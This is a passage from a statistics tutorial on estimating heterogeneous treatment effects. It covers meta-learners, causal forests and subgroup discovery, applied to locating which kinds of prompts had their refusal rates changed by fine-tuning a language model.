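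Kennedy shows how bad this can get in a simulation where the treatment has no effect, so the expected outcome follows the same jagged curve with or without it. In the simulation, 90% of the units on the right half of the curve receive the treatment, but only 10% of those on the left do. The curve fitted to the treated units came out too smooth on the left, where few units were treated, and the curve fitted to the untreated units came out too rough on the right. Subtracting one from the other gave a complicated effect curve instead of a flat line at zero.

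Künzel and colleagues found in simulations that the T-learner did best when the two outcome curves had no trends in common and the effect was very complicated. A fine-tuned model usually shares most of its base model's behavior, so a developer with paired data has little reason to prefer the T-learner to regressing D.

### When each prompt goes to only one model

In a split-traffic design there is no D to regress. The examples below still use refusals to keep the arithmetic simple. Let W be 1 if the fine-tuned model responded to the prompt and 0 if the base model did. The probability that W is 1, written e, is the *propensity score*. The developer chose e and so knows it exactly, whereas medical researchers working from hospital records have to estimate it.

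The T-learner still works here, with each fit using only the prompts that its model answered. The S-learner, with S for "single", uses one fit for everything:

1. Train μ̂(x, w) on all the prompts, with W as an extra descriptor.
2. Estimate the effect as τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0).

Because an S-learner treats W like any other feature, a lasso or a random forest may not use it, which makes the estimated effect zero. Künzel and colleagues found that leaving W out helps when the true effect is zero in many places, but biases the estimates toward zero elsewhere. In the weapons example, an S-learner would probably be right about the 94% of prompts that the fine-tune didn't affect, but it might well miss the change on the dose questions.

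Companies often try a new model on a small share of traffic first, and such an uneven split makes the T-learner's problem worse. Suppose 5% of prompts go to a fine-tuned model that behaves exactly like the base model. Both refuse 25% of one group of 400 questions and 3% of prompts overall. The base model receives 380 of the 400 questions and refuses 95, while the fine-tuned model receives 20 and refuses 5. A regularized fit pulls a group's rate toward the overall rate, and pulls harder when the group is small. If each model's fit keeps a fraction n/(n + 20) of the gap, where n is the number of prompts that model received from the group, the predicted refusal rate is 23.9% for the base model and only 14% for the fine-tuned one. The T-learner would therefore estimate that the fine-tune cut refusals in this group by 9.9 points.

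Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner partly for unequal groups like these:

1. Train μ̂₀ and μ̂₁ as in the T-learner.
2. For each prompt that the fine-tuned model answered, impute an effect of Y − μ̂₀(X). For each prompt that the base model answered, impute μ̂₁(X) − Y.
3. Regress the first set of imputed effects on the descriptors to get τ̂₁(x), and the second set to get τ̂₀(x).
4. Combine them as τ̂(x) = e τ̂₀(x) + (1 − e) τ̂₁(x).

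In the example, the imputed effects for the fine-tuned model's 20 questions average 25 − 23.9 = 1.1 points. The second regression shrinks this halfway to zero, so τ̂₁ is about 0.55. The imputed effects for the base model's 380 questions depend on the poor prediction of 14%. They average −11 points, and τ̂₀ is about −10.45 after shrinkage. Weighting τ̂₁ by 95% and τ̂₀ by 5% gives a final estimate of zero. The exact zero is a coincidence, but τ̂₁ alone would have been off by only half a point. The weighting works because τ̂₁, which gets most of the weight, uses the prediction fitted to the base model's 380 questions.

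The X-learner cannot make up for missing responses, though. If the fine-tune had raised the true refusal rate on the 400 dose questions from 5% to 25%, comparing the 20 questions in one group with the 380 in the other would give a standard error of 9.7 percentage points. Splitting the same questions evenly would reduce it to 3.4.

With enough data, the choice of learner may hardly matter. Künzel and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment that tested whether a mailing raised voter turnout. It had 38,218 people in the treated group, 191,243 in the control group and seven descriptors, and the S-, T- and X-learners gave similar estimates. In smaller samples simulated from it, the X-learner did best and the T-learner worst.

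### Building a substitute for the change score

The two remaining learners use the known assignment probability to construct a stand-in for D.

Nie and Wager named the R-learner partly after the statistician Peter Robinson, whose 1988 decomposition it uses. Let m(x) be the expected outcome at x when the developer ignores which model answered. On the dose questions with an even split, m is 15%. The fine-tuned model's refusal rate is 10 points above that and the base model's is 10 points below, so each differs from m by half the effect. In general,

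Y − m(X) = (W − e) τ(X) + noise

The R-learner works backward from this equation:

1. Train m̂(x) on all the prompts, and predict each prompt's outcome with a fit that did not use that prompt.
2. Choose the function τ that minimizes the average of [(Y − m̂(X)) − (W − e) τ(X)]², a quantity known as the R-loss, plus any regularization.

Its main attraction is that the developer can use a flexible method for m and a simple one for τ. To test this, Nie and Wager added a known effect to data from a study of get-out-the-vote calls, where the calls had no detectable effect on turnout. They used boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, for the first step. The mean squared error against the known effect was 0.00047 when they used the lasso for the second step and 0.00123 when they used boosting for both steps.

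The DR-learner ("doubly robust") goes through a number called a *pseudo-outcome*:

1. Train μ̂₀ and μ̂₁ on one part of the data, and estimate e if it is unknown.
2. For each prompt in another part, compute φ = (W − e)/(e(1 − e)) × (Y − μ̂_W(X)) + μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X), where μ̂_W is the prediction for whichever model answered.
3. Regress φ on the descriptors.

The second part of φ is the T-learner's estimate, and the first part corrects it using the observed response. Suppose a dose question has a predicted refusal rate of 0.05 for the original model and 0.25 for the fine-tuned model, and e = 0.5. If the question goes to the fine-tuned model, the multiplier is 0.5/0.25 = 2. A refusal then gives φ = 2 × (1 − 0.25) + 0.20 = 1.70, and an answer gives φ = 2 × (0 − 0.25) + 0.20 = −0.30.

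| Model that answered | Score if refused | Score if not refused | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned (refuses 25%) | 1.70 | −0.30 | 0.25 × 1.70 − 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Base (refuses 5%) | −1.70 | 0.30 | 0.95 × 0.30 − 0.05 × 1.70 = 0.20 |

No single score is close to the true effect of 0.20, but their average is exactly 0.20. With an even split, the R-learner fits the same scores if m̂ is the average of μ̂₀ and μ̂₁.

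The average stays correct even when the predictions are poor, as long as e is right. If the developer had set both predicted rates to 0, the scores would still average 0.20 over the two groups, and their variance would rise only from 0.47 to 0.56. Kennedy proves more generally that, up to constant factors, the DR-learner's squared error exceeds the oracle's by at most the error in e times the error in the outcome predictions, a product that is zero when the developer knows e.

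The constant factors still matter in practice. On a dose question, the variance of D is 0.235, and the pseudo-outcome's variance is twice that even with perfect predictions. In a 5% rollout, the multiplier for the fine-tuned model's prompts rises from 2 to 20. The pseudo-outcome is then 15.2 for a refusal from that model and −4.8 for an answer, and its variance is about 3.8, or sixteen times that of D. A few refusals from the fine-tuned model could therefore dominate the final regression.

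### How the learners compare in benchmarks

Much of the advice on choosing a learner comes from simulations, where the researcher knows the true τ(x). *A Tutorial Introduction to Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Meta-learners* summarizes a large simulation study by Okasa, with 500 to 32,000 units and 100 descriptors, 95 of them irrelevant. Okasa recommends the X-learner when one group makes up at least 85% of the sample, and the DR- or R-learner when the groups are equal. When one group makes up 75%, he prefers the X-learner for samples of up to 2,000 and the DR-learner for samples of 8,000 or more. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) also relies on simulations to choose the X- and R-learners as strong baselines.

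Okasa's advice, by which the X-learner should have done best here, has not held up very well on real data. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026) tested the methods on 13.98 million customer records from the advertising company Criteo, with 85% of the customers treated. It scored each method by its Qini coefficient, which measures how much more of the total effect one captures by picking customers in order of predicted effect than by picking at random. The S-learner scored 0.376, the X-learner 0.362 and the T-learner 0.350. These gaps are small and come from a single split of the data, so they are stronger evidence that the X-learner has no clear advantage than that the S-learner is better.

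*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) found that a different learner, the X-learner with boosted trees, ranked first on the same customers when the outcome was purchases instead of website visits and the ranking averaged several measures. The full comparison covered all five learners on 117 datasets, 112 of which combined real descriptors with simulated outcomes. The X-learner with boosted trees also ranked best when judged against the true effects in the simulated outcomes. On the real datasets, where Panagopoulos could use only measures that don't require the true effect, the S-learner with boosted trees ranked best.

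Yu and Sun (2024) report the most discouraging results in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* They fitted 16 models to each of 43,200 datasets drawn from 12 large randomized trials, then tested the fitted models on separate data from the same trials. In 62% of cases, the fitted model had a larger squared error than predicting zero effect for everyone. The table gives this failure rate for four of the learners (the X-learner was not included), excluding the 4% of datasets on which every model failed.

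| Learner | Worse than zero, with boosted trees | Worse than zero, with ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| S | 6.3% | 31.2% |
| T | 76.7% | 64.1% |
| DR | 71.4% | 59.2% |
| R | 84.6% | 61.2% |

These rates probably overstate the risk for a developer running an A/B test. Yu and Sun made the treatment depend on the descriptors in the training data, so their models had to correct for that dependence, which random assignment removes. The S-learner may also have done well partly because it shrinks its estimates toward zero, which reduces average error if most effects are small. A developer looking for a strong effect in 4% of prompts has a different goal, and could reasonably run an S-learner alongside an X- or DR-learner. Where the learners disagree and the outcome doesn't depend on a user's reaction, the developer can run the stored prompts through both the original and fine-tuned models and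 use the paired data to resolve the disagreement.

### Judging the fit without the true effect

With paired data, the developer can hold out some prompts, predict their change scores, and compute the mean squared error. Even a perfect fit will look unimpressive by this measure. In the weapons example, the two models disagree on about 5.6% of prompts, so predicting no change anywhere gives an error of 0.0561. Predicting the average effect of 1.5 percentage points everywhere gives 0.0558. Predicting the true effect for each kind of prompt still gives 0.0520, all of it from random variation in single responses. The developer should therefore compare the errors of different fits, since most of that noise cancels in the differences, and always include the zero and constant predictions in the comparison.

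The same approach works for split traffic, with the R-loss in place of the squared error. When Nie and Wager compared the lasso and boosting on held-out voters, the R-losses were 0.1781 and 0.1783. That tiny gap correctly picked out the lasso, whose true error was less than half as large. Yu and Sun warn that a loss can favor the learner built on the same assumptions, so an R-learner that wins on R-loss has not proved much. They propose a simpler statistic:

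Q̂ = average of [τ̂(X)² − 2 τ̂(X) η]

Here η is Y/e for a prompt that went to the fine-tuned model and −Y/(1 − e) for one that went to the base model. For paired data, D can replace η. Q̂ estimates the squared error minus a constant that is the same for every fit, and a prediction of zero effect for every prompt scores exactly 0. A fit with a positive score on held-out prompts is therefore probably less accurate than predicting zero effect.

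A developer who mainly wants to know where to look may care more about the order of the predictions than their size. Panagopoulos describes uplift@20, the measured effect among the 20% of units with the highest predictions. This cutoff is too coarse for the weapons example, where the fine-tune affected only 6% of prompts. Any fit that puts those 600 prompts in the top 2,000 gets the same score of 7.5 points. The top 2% or 5% would be more informative, and so would a measure called RATE AUTOC, which puts more weight on the highest-ranked units. The bottom of the ranking is worth checking too, since a fine-tune can lower refusals. However, ranking measures don't detect errors in size. For example, Yu and Sun point out that adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the Qini score unchanged.

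Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, treat the fitted τ̂ only as a proxy for the true effect and examine it in three ways. First, they find the best linear prediction of the effect from the proxy, which a developer with paired data can do by regressing the held-out change scores on τ̂. A slope near 1 means the predictions are about the right size. A slope between 0 and 1 means they exaggerate the differences between prompts, and a slope near 0 means they carry little information. Second, they sort the units into groups by predicted effect and measure the average effect in each group. Third, they compare the average characteristics of the most and least affected units. In the weapons example, this comparison would show that the most affected prompts include many questions about medicine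 doses, even if the developer had never thought to test them.

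## Growing causal trees and forests

A meta-learner predicts an effect for each prompt, while a *causal tree* also divides the prompts into regions and estimates one effect per region. The tree sorts prompts with yes-or-no questions about their descriptors, such as "Does it mention a weapon?" or "Is it under 50 words?", until each prompt reaches a region, called a *leaf*. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) adapted the idea from regression trees, which predict outcomes in the same way.

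### How a tree chooses its splits

The algorithm builds the tree from the top down:

1. Put all the prompts in one group.
2. List every way to split the group in two with a single descriptor. A yes-or-no tag gives one candidate split, and a number such as length gives one for each possible cutoff.
3. Estimate the fine-tune's effect on both sides of every candidate. With paired data this is the mean change score, and with split traffic it is the fine-tuned model's refusal rate minus the base model's.
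4. Keep the split that best separates the effects, then repeat from step 2 within each side until the groups reach a minimum size.

Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, score a split of n prompts into n_L on the left and n_R on the right by

(n_L n_R / n²)(τ_L − τ_R)²

where τ_L and τ_R are the estimated effects on the two sides. The second factor grows as the effects move apart. The first is largest for an even split, where it equals 0.25, and it makes it harder for a handful of extreme prompts to win. With paired data, the score is exactly the amount by which the split reduces the mean squared error of predicting D.

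In the weapons example, splitting off the weapons requests scores 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.35 − 0.0082)² = 0.0023.

| Prompts split off | Number | Their effect | Effect on the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests | 200 | 35 points | 0.8 points | 0.0023 |
| Dose questions | 400 | 20 points | 0.7 points | 0.0014 |
| A random half | 5,000 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 0 |

The first split therefore isolates the change that the developer intended. A developer who stopped after this split would see a rise of 35 points on weapons requests and less than one point on the rest, and would probably conclude that the fine-tune had worked. The second split, among the remaining 9,800 prompts, separates out the dose questions and scores 0.0016. Together the two splits reduce the squared error to 0.0520, the same as predicting the true effects.

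The order of the splits depends on the available descriptors. If a tag for "mentions a dangerous substance" covered both the harmless questions and the weapons requests, splitting off those 600 prompts would score 0.0035 and come first. A later split would then have to separate the two groups. The developer should therefore let the tree grow past the first few splits. They could also set aside the prompts the fine-tune targeted and grow the tree on the rest.

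Random variation gives even a useless split a positive score. With 10,000 change scores, a split unrelated to the effect scores about 0.000006 on average, and the best of a thousand such splits typically scores about 0.00007. The two real splits score far higher. But a region with a 20-point effect and only 17 prompts would also score about 0.00007, so the developer couldn't reliably tell it from noise.

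For split traffic, Athey and Imbens subtract a penalty for leaves whose effects will be hard to estimate. With N prompts for choosing the splits and another N for estimating the effects, the penalty is

(2/N) × the sum over leaves of [S₁²/e + S₀²/(1 − e)]

where S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the fine-tuned and base models' outcomes within a leaf, and e is the share of prompts sent to the fine-tuned model. With N = 10,000 and an even split of traffic, a leaf of dose questions adds about 0.00009. Splitting off such a region is therefore worthwhile only if it contains at least 24 or so of the 10,000 prompts. In the ordinary prediction setting, which includes predicting D from paired data, Athey and Imbens find that the penalty makes very little difference to the choice of splits.

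They also compare their rule with one that chooses splits by how well the tree predicts outcomes. The outcome-based rule ranks two splits equally if they improve the predictions equally, even if the effect differs across only one of them. This would be a serious drawback for studying a fine-tune. The original and fine-tuned models share most of their behavior, so the best split for predicting refusals will often separate prompts that both models refuse from prompts that both answer.

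Every extra split improves the fit to the data used to choose it. Developers therefore usually grow a large tree and then prune it, with held-out prompts determining how many leaves to keep.

### Leaves that are too small or too large

When the effect doesn't vary within a group, the algorithm can only choose among random fluctuations. The largest of these often occur at splits that leave very few prompts on one side. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, prove this for trees without a minimum leaf size when the true effect is the same for every unit. Their bound implies that, in large samples, the first split has at least an 18% chance of leaving √n or fewer of the n units on one side. For 10,000 prompts, √n is 100.

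Switching to paired data doesn't help, because the result also applies to ordinary regression trees. Honest estimation, which estimates each leaf's effect on separate data, doesn't help either, because a small leaf gives a noisy estimate on any data. The average error over all units can still be low, since few units fall in such leaves, but that doesn't help a developer much, who will look first at the leaves with the most extreme effects.

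The usual remedy is a minimum leaf size, which limits the noise in each leaf's estimate. But a large minimum can hide small regions. If the minimum is 50, a region with ten prompts has to share its leaf with at least 40 other prompts. If those show no effect, a 20-point effect in the region averages out to at most 4 points across the leaf. Cattaneo and colleagues note that software defaults are often low. One package requires only two treated and two control units per leaf by default, although its example code uses 20.

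Much of the theory of forests assumes a balance rule instead, under which every split must leave at least a share α of the group on each side. Isolating a region that contains a share η of the prompts then takes at least log(1/η)/log(1/α) splits, rounded up. If α is 20% and weapons requests are 2% of the prompts, isolating them takes at least three splits. This also requires a numeric descriptor, such as a score for how much a prompt resembles a weapons request. With a yes-or-no tag, the rule forbids the split until other splits have produced a group that is at least one-fifth weapons requests.

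### Averaging many trees

A single tree is unstable because a slightly different sample can change an early split and everything below it. A *causal forest* combines many trees, often thousands. To make the trees differ, the algorithm grows each one on a random subsample of the prompts and usually limits each split to a random selection of the descriptors.

Wager and Athey average the trees' estimates. Athey and colleagues instead use the trees to decide which prompts are similar to the one of interest. If L_b(x) is the leaf of tree b that contains x, and B is the number of trees, the weight on prompt i is

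α_i(x) = (1/B) × the sum over trees of [1/|L_b(x)| if prompt i is in L_b(x), and 0 otherwise]

Suppose a forest has only two trees, and a new question about ibuprofen falls in a leaf with 20 prompts in one tree and 50 in the other. A prompt in both leaves gets a weight of (1/20 + 1/50)/2 = 0.035. A prompt in only the larger leaf gets 0.01, and one in neither gets zero. The weights always add up to 1.

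With split traffic, the estimate of τ(x) is the fine-tuned model's weighted refusal rate minus the base model's. Athey and colleagues prefer weights because estimates from small leaves can in general be biased, and averaging doesn't remove bias. In their simulated experiments with random assignment and 20 descriptors, their forest's squared error was less than half that of Wager and Athey's version with 800 units, and about a quarter lower with 1,600.

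*Variable importance for causal forests* (2023) describes how, in practice, the algorithm first subtracts predicted values from the outcome and the treatment, much as the R-learner does. This centering matters most when the treatment depends on the descriptors. In simulations by Athey and colleagues where the treatment depended on the descriptors and the true effect was zero, centering reduced the squared error by 75–88%. It made almost no difference when treatment was randomly assigned, but in that simulation the descriptors influenced the outcome only through the treatment effect, so there was little to subtract.

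Paired data makes most of this machinery unnecessary. Athey and colleagues show that when the target is an ordinary mean, their method is exactly a regression forest, the standard tool for predicting a number. The developer can therefore train a regression forest to predict D. The estimate is

τ̂(x) = the sum over prompts of α_i(x) D_i

and it makes no difference whether one averages the trees or the prompts. There is no assignment probability to estimate, and a leaf doesn't need enough prompts from each model, because every prompt has a response from both.

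### Where the confidence intervals come from

A forest can also give a confidence interval for τ(x), which requires estimating how much the prediction would vary if the developer had drawn different prompts. Wager and Athey estimate this by measuring, for each prompt, how strongly the trees' estimates depend on whether that prompt was in the subsample. Athey and colleagues use the bootstrap of little bags, which works because an estimate from a random half of the data differs from the full estimate by about as much as the full estimate differs from the truth.

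The algorithm draws a random half of the prompts, grows a small "bag" of trees using only that half, and repeats this with many other halves. The bags' averages vary for two reasons: they come from different prompts, and each contains only a few trees. Subtracting the second source of variation leaves the sampling variance:

sampling variance = variance between bag averages − (variance within bags)/(ℓ − 1)

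where ℓ is the number of trees in a bag. Suppose a forest predicts a rise of 20 points for a dose question. If the averages of five-tree bags have a variance of 0.0020, and trees within the same bag have a variance of 0.0044, the sampling variance is 0.0020 − 0.0044/4 = 0.0009. The standard error is then 3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 26.

Both papers prove that intervals of this kind have the right coverage as the sample grows, under several conditions:

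- The trees are honest, so no tree uses the same outcome both to place its splits and to estimate an effect.
- Every split obeys the balance rule, and every descriptor has some minimum chance of being the one used.
- The subsamples grow with the data but become a vanishing share of it.
- The expected outcomes change gradually with the descriptors, without jumps.
- The prompts are independent draws from the population.

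An ordinary random forest usually breaks the first condition, so the developer should choose software that offers honest trees. Prompts from shared templates break the last condition and will probably make the intervals too narrow. An interval has 95% coverage only for a prompt chosen in advance, so the coverage no longer holds if the developer scans 10,000 predictions and picks the highest.

Coverage can be poor even when the conditions hold. Wager and Athey simulated 10,000 units with an effect that peaked sharply in one corner of the descriptor space. When the forest used only the two descriptors that mattered, its 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time. Adding six irrelevant descriptors lowered this to 73%, although the mean squared error rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. Coverage fell because the forest averaged units at the peak with less affected neighbors, which biased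 its estimates of the largest effects downward. Developers most want to measure these effects, so it is safer to use a forest to locate a region than to report its interval for the effect there.

In the same simulation with eight descriptors, a simpler method that averages each unit's ten nearest neighbors had a squared error of 0.29, about ten times the forest's. Its intervals contained the true effect 90% of the time, but mainly because they were much wider than the forest's.

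### What text makes harder

Wager and Athey's main simulations used at most 30 descriptors, whereas an embedding of a prompt has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A tree splits on one dimension at a time, and a topic such as medicine is usually spread over many of them. Suppose that 70% of the dose questions, but only 50% of the everyday prompts, lie above some cutoff on one dimension. After the tree has separated out the weapons requests, a split at that cutoff scores about 0.00001, compared with 0.0016 for a split on a perfect tag. The best of a thousand irrelevant splits would usually score higher than the split at the cutoff. The developer would need about 60,000 prompts, instead of 10,000, before the real split scored as high as the best irrelevant one. A forest can combine many weak splits, but many of its other splits will be on noise.

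The guarantee for the intervals becomes meaningless with hundreds of descriptors. Wager and Athey require the subsample size to grow in proportion to n^β, where β is less than 1 but above a limit that rises with the number of descriptors. At the most favorable settings their theorem allows, the limit is 0.935 for two descriptors and 0.9998 for 768, a common embedding size. With 768 descriptors, the number of prompts would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^1600 to halve each subsample's share of the data. Wager and Athey leave forests in high dimensions to future work.

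Adding useful tags to a raw embedding doesn't solve the problem. If each split can choose among 30 randomly selected descriptors, a single tag added to 768 embedding dimensions will be available at only 4% of splits. It is probably better to condense the embedding first, for example into a few dozen topic clusters or the sparse features described earlier.

Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024) faced a milder version of this problem in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*. They studied how much low combat stress, compared with high, reduced post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among 2,542 US soldiers, using 410 descriptors recorded before deployment. They trained a forest to predict the outcome, then kept the quarter of the descriptors it relied on most. A causal forest using just those descriptors ranked held-out soldiers by effect about as well as one using all 410.

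The shortcut is risky for fine-tunes because a descriptor can predict the change in refusals without predicting refusals overall. If a fine-tune raised refusals from 0% to 4% on questions about tax, the average over the two models would be 2%, the same as for everyday prompts. A filter based on predicting refusals could therefore drop the tax tag. With paired data, the developer can avoid this by ranking descriptors with a forest that predicts D.

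Smoothing is a separate problem that can arise even with good descriptors. A fine-tuned model might react to a single word, so that refusals jump by 20 points between two nearly identical questions. This breaks the condition that outcomes change gradually. Suppose that 60% of the forest's weight for a dose question falls on other dose questions and 40% on unaffected health questions. The forest will predict a rise of 12 points instead of 20. It will also predict a rise for some health questions that the fine-tune didn't affect. The predictions then change gradually across a sharp boundary, and no cutoff on them recovers the true region.

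### From predictions to a candidate region

A forest with thousands of trees has no single set of leaves for the developer to read, so many people look first at variable importance. Sverdrup and colleagues describe this measure in grf, the package by Athey and colleagues, as a simple count of how often the trees split on each descriptor.

Such a count doesn't define a region. If "mentions a medicine" ranks highly, the developer still doesn't know whether refusals rose or fell on those prompts, or whether all of them were affected or only short ones that also mention a dose. Related descriptors also divide the splits between them, so five tags that all roughly mean "medical" may each look unimportant, even though any one of them would rank at the top if the other four were removed. And because the trees keep splitting whether or not the effect varies, some descriptors will rank above others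 even when the fine-tune changed nothing.

Sverdrup and colleagues used importance only as a starting point, then compared the distributions of six highly ranked descriptors among the soldiers with the highest and lowest predicted effects. The most affected soldiers had reported more severe symptoms of anxiety, depression and similar problems before deployment. In a linear summary of the effect, each of four symptom scores was statistically significant on its own, but none was when all four were included together. The researchers could therefore describe the affected soldiers as having had poor mental health beforehand, but couldn't single out anxiety or any other symptom. A developer with overlapping tags for medicine, health and drugs will probably face the same ambiguity.

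A shallow tree can turn the forest's predictions into an explicit rule. The developer fits an ordinary regression tree, limited to two or three levels of splits, to the forest's prediction τ̂(x) for each prompt. The forest can use embeddings or any other descriptors, but the shallow tree should use only ones that people can read, such as tags and length. Wager and Athey cite earlier work that summarized estimated effects with trees in a similar way, and note that it lacked formal guarantees.

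In the weapons example, suppose that after smoothing, the forest predicts effects of about 30 points for weapons requests, 12 for dose questions and 1 for everything else. A two-level tree would first split off the weapons requests and then, among the rest, the prompts tagged as dose questions. One of the resulting regions would be "asks about a medicine dose or household chemical, and is not a weapons request". The predicted effect there would be 12 points, although the true effect is 20. The developer can use the rule to define the region, but should estimate the effect again from the change scores of separate prompts.

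A summary tree can fit the forest's predictions well and still describe noise. Those predictions are much smoother than the change scores, so a few splits may reproduce them almost perfectly, even if the forest has fitted noise. The developer can reduce this risk by fitting the tree to the forest's predictions for prompts it wasn't trained on, after checking that those predictions are more accurate than a constant.

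If the forest predicts held-out change scores well but the shallow tree can't reproduce those predictions, the readable descriptors probably lack something that the embedding contains. The developer can then read the prompts with the highest predicted scores, write a new tag for what they seem to have in common, and refit the shallow tree.

If the developer has a tag that matches the affected prompts, a single tree grown directly on D will isolate them, and the forest adds little. The forest is most useful when no such tag exists. Even then, the summary tree chooses its splits one at a time and must assign every prompt to a leaf, so it may miss a short rule that a direct search over combinations of tags would find.

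## Finding regions that people can read

*Subgroup discovery* searches directly for short rules, such as "mentions a medicine and asks for an amount", that pick out prompts with an unusual average change. The regions it finds can overlap and may leave out most prompts, whereas a tree puts every prompt in exactly one leaf.

### Scoring a region

Each rule consists of conditions joined by "and". A condition tests one descriptor, for example whether the prompt has a certain tag or is under 50 words long. To compare rules, the search needs a quality score, and *Subgroup Discovery in Unstructured Data* (2022) describes the usual trade-off between a region's size and how far its average differs from the population's. For change scores, a common form is

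quality = (n_S/n)^a × (D̄_S − D̄)

where n_S of the n prompts are in the region, D̄_S is their average change, and D̄ is the average change over all prompts. The developer chooses the exponent a. Low values favor small regions with large changes, and high values favor large regions.

In the weapons example, the exponent decides which region comes first.

| Region | Prompts | Change above average | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
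|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests | 200 | 33.5 points | 0.335 | 0.047 | 0.0067 |
| Dose questions | 400 | 18.5 points | 0.185 | 0.037 | 0.0074 |
| Both groups together | 600 | 23.5 points | 0.235 | 0.058 | 0.0141 |
| One prompt that only the fine-tuned model refused | 1 | 98.5 points | 0.985 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The weapons requests score higher than the dose questions with a = 0.5, but the order reverses at about a = 0.86, so the dose questions score higher with a = 1. Both orders are valid because the two scores measure different things. With a = 1, multiplying the score by 10,000 gives the number of refusals beyond what the average change would produce, which is 67 for the weapons requests and 74 for the dose questions. That suits a developer who cares about how many users the change affects. With a = 0.5, the score is roughly proportional to the number of standard errors between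 the region's change and the average, so it favors changes that are hard to explain by chance. With a = 0, any single prompt that only the fine-tuned model happened to refuse gets the highest score.

The third row shows that a tag covering both groups, such as "mentions a dangerous substance", would rank first with a = 0.5 or a = 1. As with trees, the developer can set aside the prompts that the fine-tune targeted and search the rest. They should also repeat the search with the sign of D flipped, since this score only finds regions where refusals rose more than average.

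### Searching the rules

With 1,000 conditions and up to three per rule, there are about 167 million possible rules. Most software therefore uses *beam search*, which *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) sets out as follows:

1. Score every single condition and keep the best w, where w is the beam width.
2. Add each condition to each rule in the beam, score the longer rules, and again keep the best w.
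3. Repeat until the rules reach the maximum length, then return the best rule from any round.

With a width of 25, this scores only about 51,000 rules. The version in *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) also rejects any rule that covers too few cases.

Suppose the developer has no tag for dose questions, but has one for "mentions a medicine or chemical" and another for "asks for an amount". Each covers 1,000 prompts, including all 400 dose questions and no weapons requests. Either tag alone has an average effect of 8 points and scores 0.021 with a = 0.5. If only the dose questions have both tags, requiring both raises the score to 0.037. A tree would have to choose one of these tags, or something better, as its first split. The beam keeps 25 candidate rules, so a condition that ranks tenth in the first round can still be part of the winning rule.

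Beam search can miss a region whose conditions look useless on their own. For example, another fine-tune with the same average effect of 1.5 points might have a 20-point effect on 50 prompts that have both of two tags, each covering 2,000 prompts. If the other prompts with those tags are unaffected, each tag has an average effect of 0.5 points. That is below the overall average, so both tags score below zero and will probably drop out in the first round. A developer with about 100 conditions can avoid this by scoring every pair, since 100 conditions form only 4,950 pairs.

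Numeric descriptors need cutoffs, and beam search usually picks them from a fixed list. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) describes an alternative, the patient rule induction method (PRIM). PRIM starts with all the data and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one end of one descriptor's range, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the best-scoring region. It would suit descriptors such as length or similarity to a topic, where the developer doesn't know beforehand where an effect begins.

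The best rules on a list are often near-copies of each other. The method in *Robust subgroup discovery* deals with this by adding one rule at a time and searching only the data that no earlier rule covers. After finding the weapons requests, it would search the other 9,800 prompts for the next rule.

### Two methods from clinical trials

Medical statisticians have developed similar searches for trials where each patient receives only one treatment. One is SIDES (Subgroup Identification based on Differential Effect Search). Like a causal tree, it looks for the cutoff on each descriptor that best separates the treatment effects, but it then keeps searching only within the parts where the treatment worked better.

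*A novel application of a data mining technique to study intersections* used SIDES to find groups of young Canadians in which the mental health of males and females differed most, with sex in place of the treatment. The researchers chose SIDES because it returns several subgroups that may overlap, instead of dividing everyone into separate groups. *Application of structured statistical analyses to identify a biomarker* used SIDES to study the asthma drug tralokinumab. Earlier analyses had suggested two biomarkers that might predict who benefits, and SIDES supplied the cutoffs. A developer could likewise use SIDES to find the length or similarity score at which a suspected effect starts.

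*Subgroup identification from randomized clinical trial data* (Foster, Taylor and Ruberg, 2011) introduced a two-step method called Virtual Twins. The first step predicts each patient's response with and without the treatment, as though the patient had a twin in the other group, and takes the difference. The second step fits a tree to these differences and reports the leaves where the predicted benefit is large. This is similar to fitting a summary tree to a causal forest's predictions. Paired data already contain both responses, so the developer can skip the first step and fit the tree to D.

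*A serious game for children with Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* used Virtual Twins to find 73 children who seemed to benefit more than average, based on a rating of planning and organizing skills. They were 26 girls, plus 47 boys who had lower hyperactivity scores and at least some symptoms of conduct disorder. This rule is easy to read and apply to a new child. The estimated effect was 2.17 in this subgroup and 0.65 in all the children. The 2.17 is probably too high, because the researchers estimated it on the same children they used to find the subgroup.

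### Whether the same region comes back

*An Application of the Patient Rule-Induction Method to Detect Clinically Meaningful Subgroups* lists instability among the weaknesses of tree-based subgroup methods, and direct searches have the same problem. The developer can measure this instability by resampling the prompts many times, running the whole search on each sample, and comparing the regions found.

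Researchers should compare rules from different runs by the prompts each rule covers, since two rules with different wording may select nearly the same ones. A standard measure is the Jaccard index, the number of prompts that both rules cover divided by the number that at least one covers. If one run's rule covers 400 of the original prompts, another's covers 420, and they share 360, the index is 360/460, or 78%.

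The order of the regions is usually less stable than the regions themselves. With a = 1, the dose questions rank above the weapons requests by 74 excess refusals to 67, but that difference has a standard error of about 14. Even if both regions appeared in every resample, the weapons requests would come first in roughly three out of ten. The developer should therefore look at the first several regions and not attach much meaning to their order.

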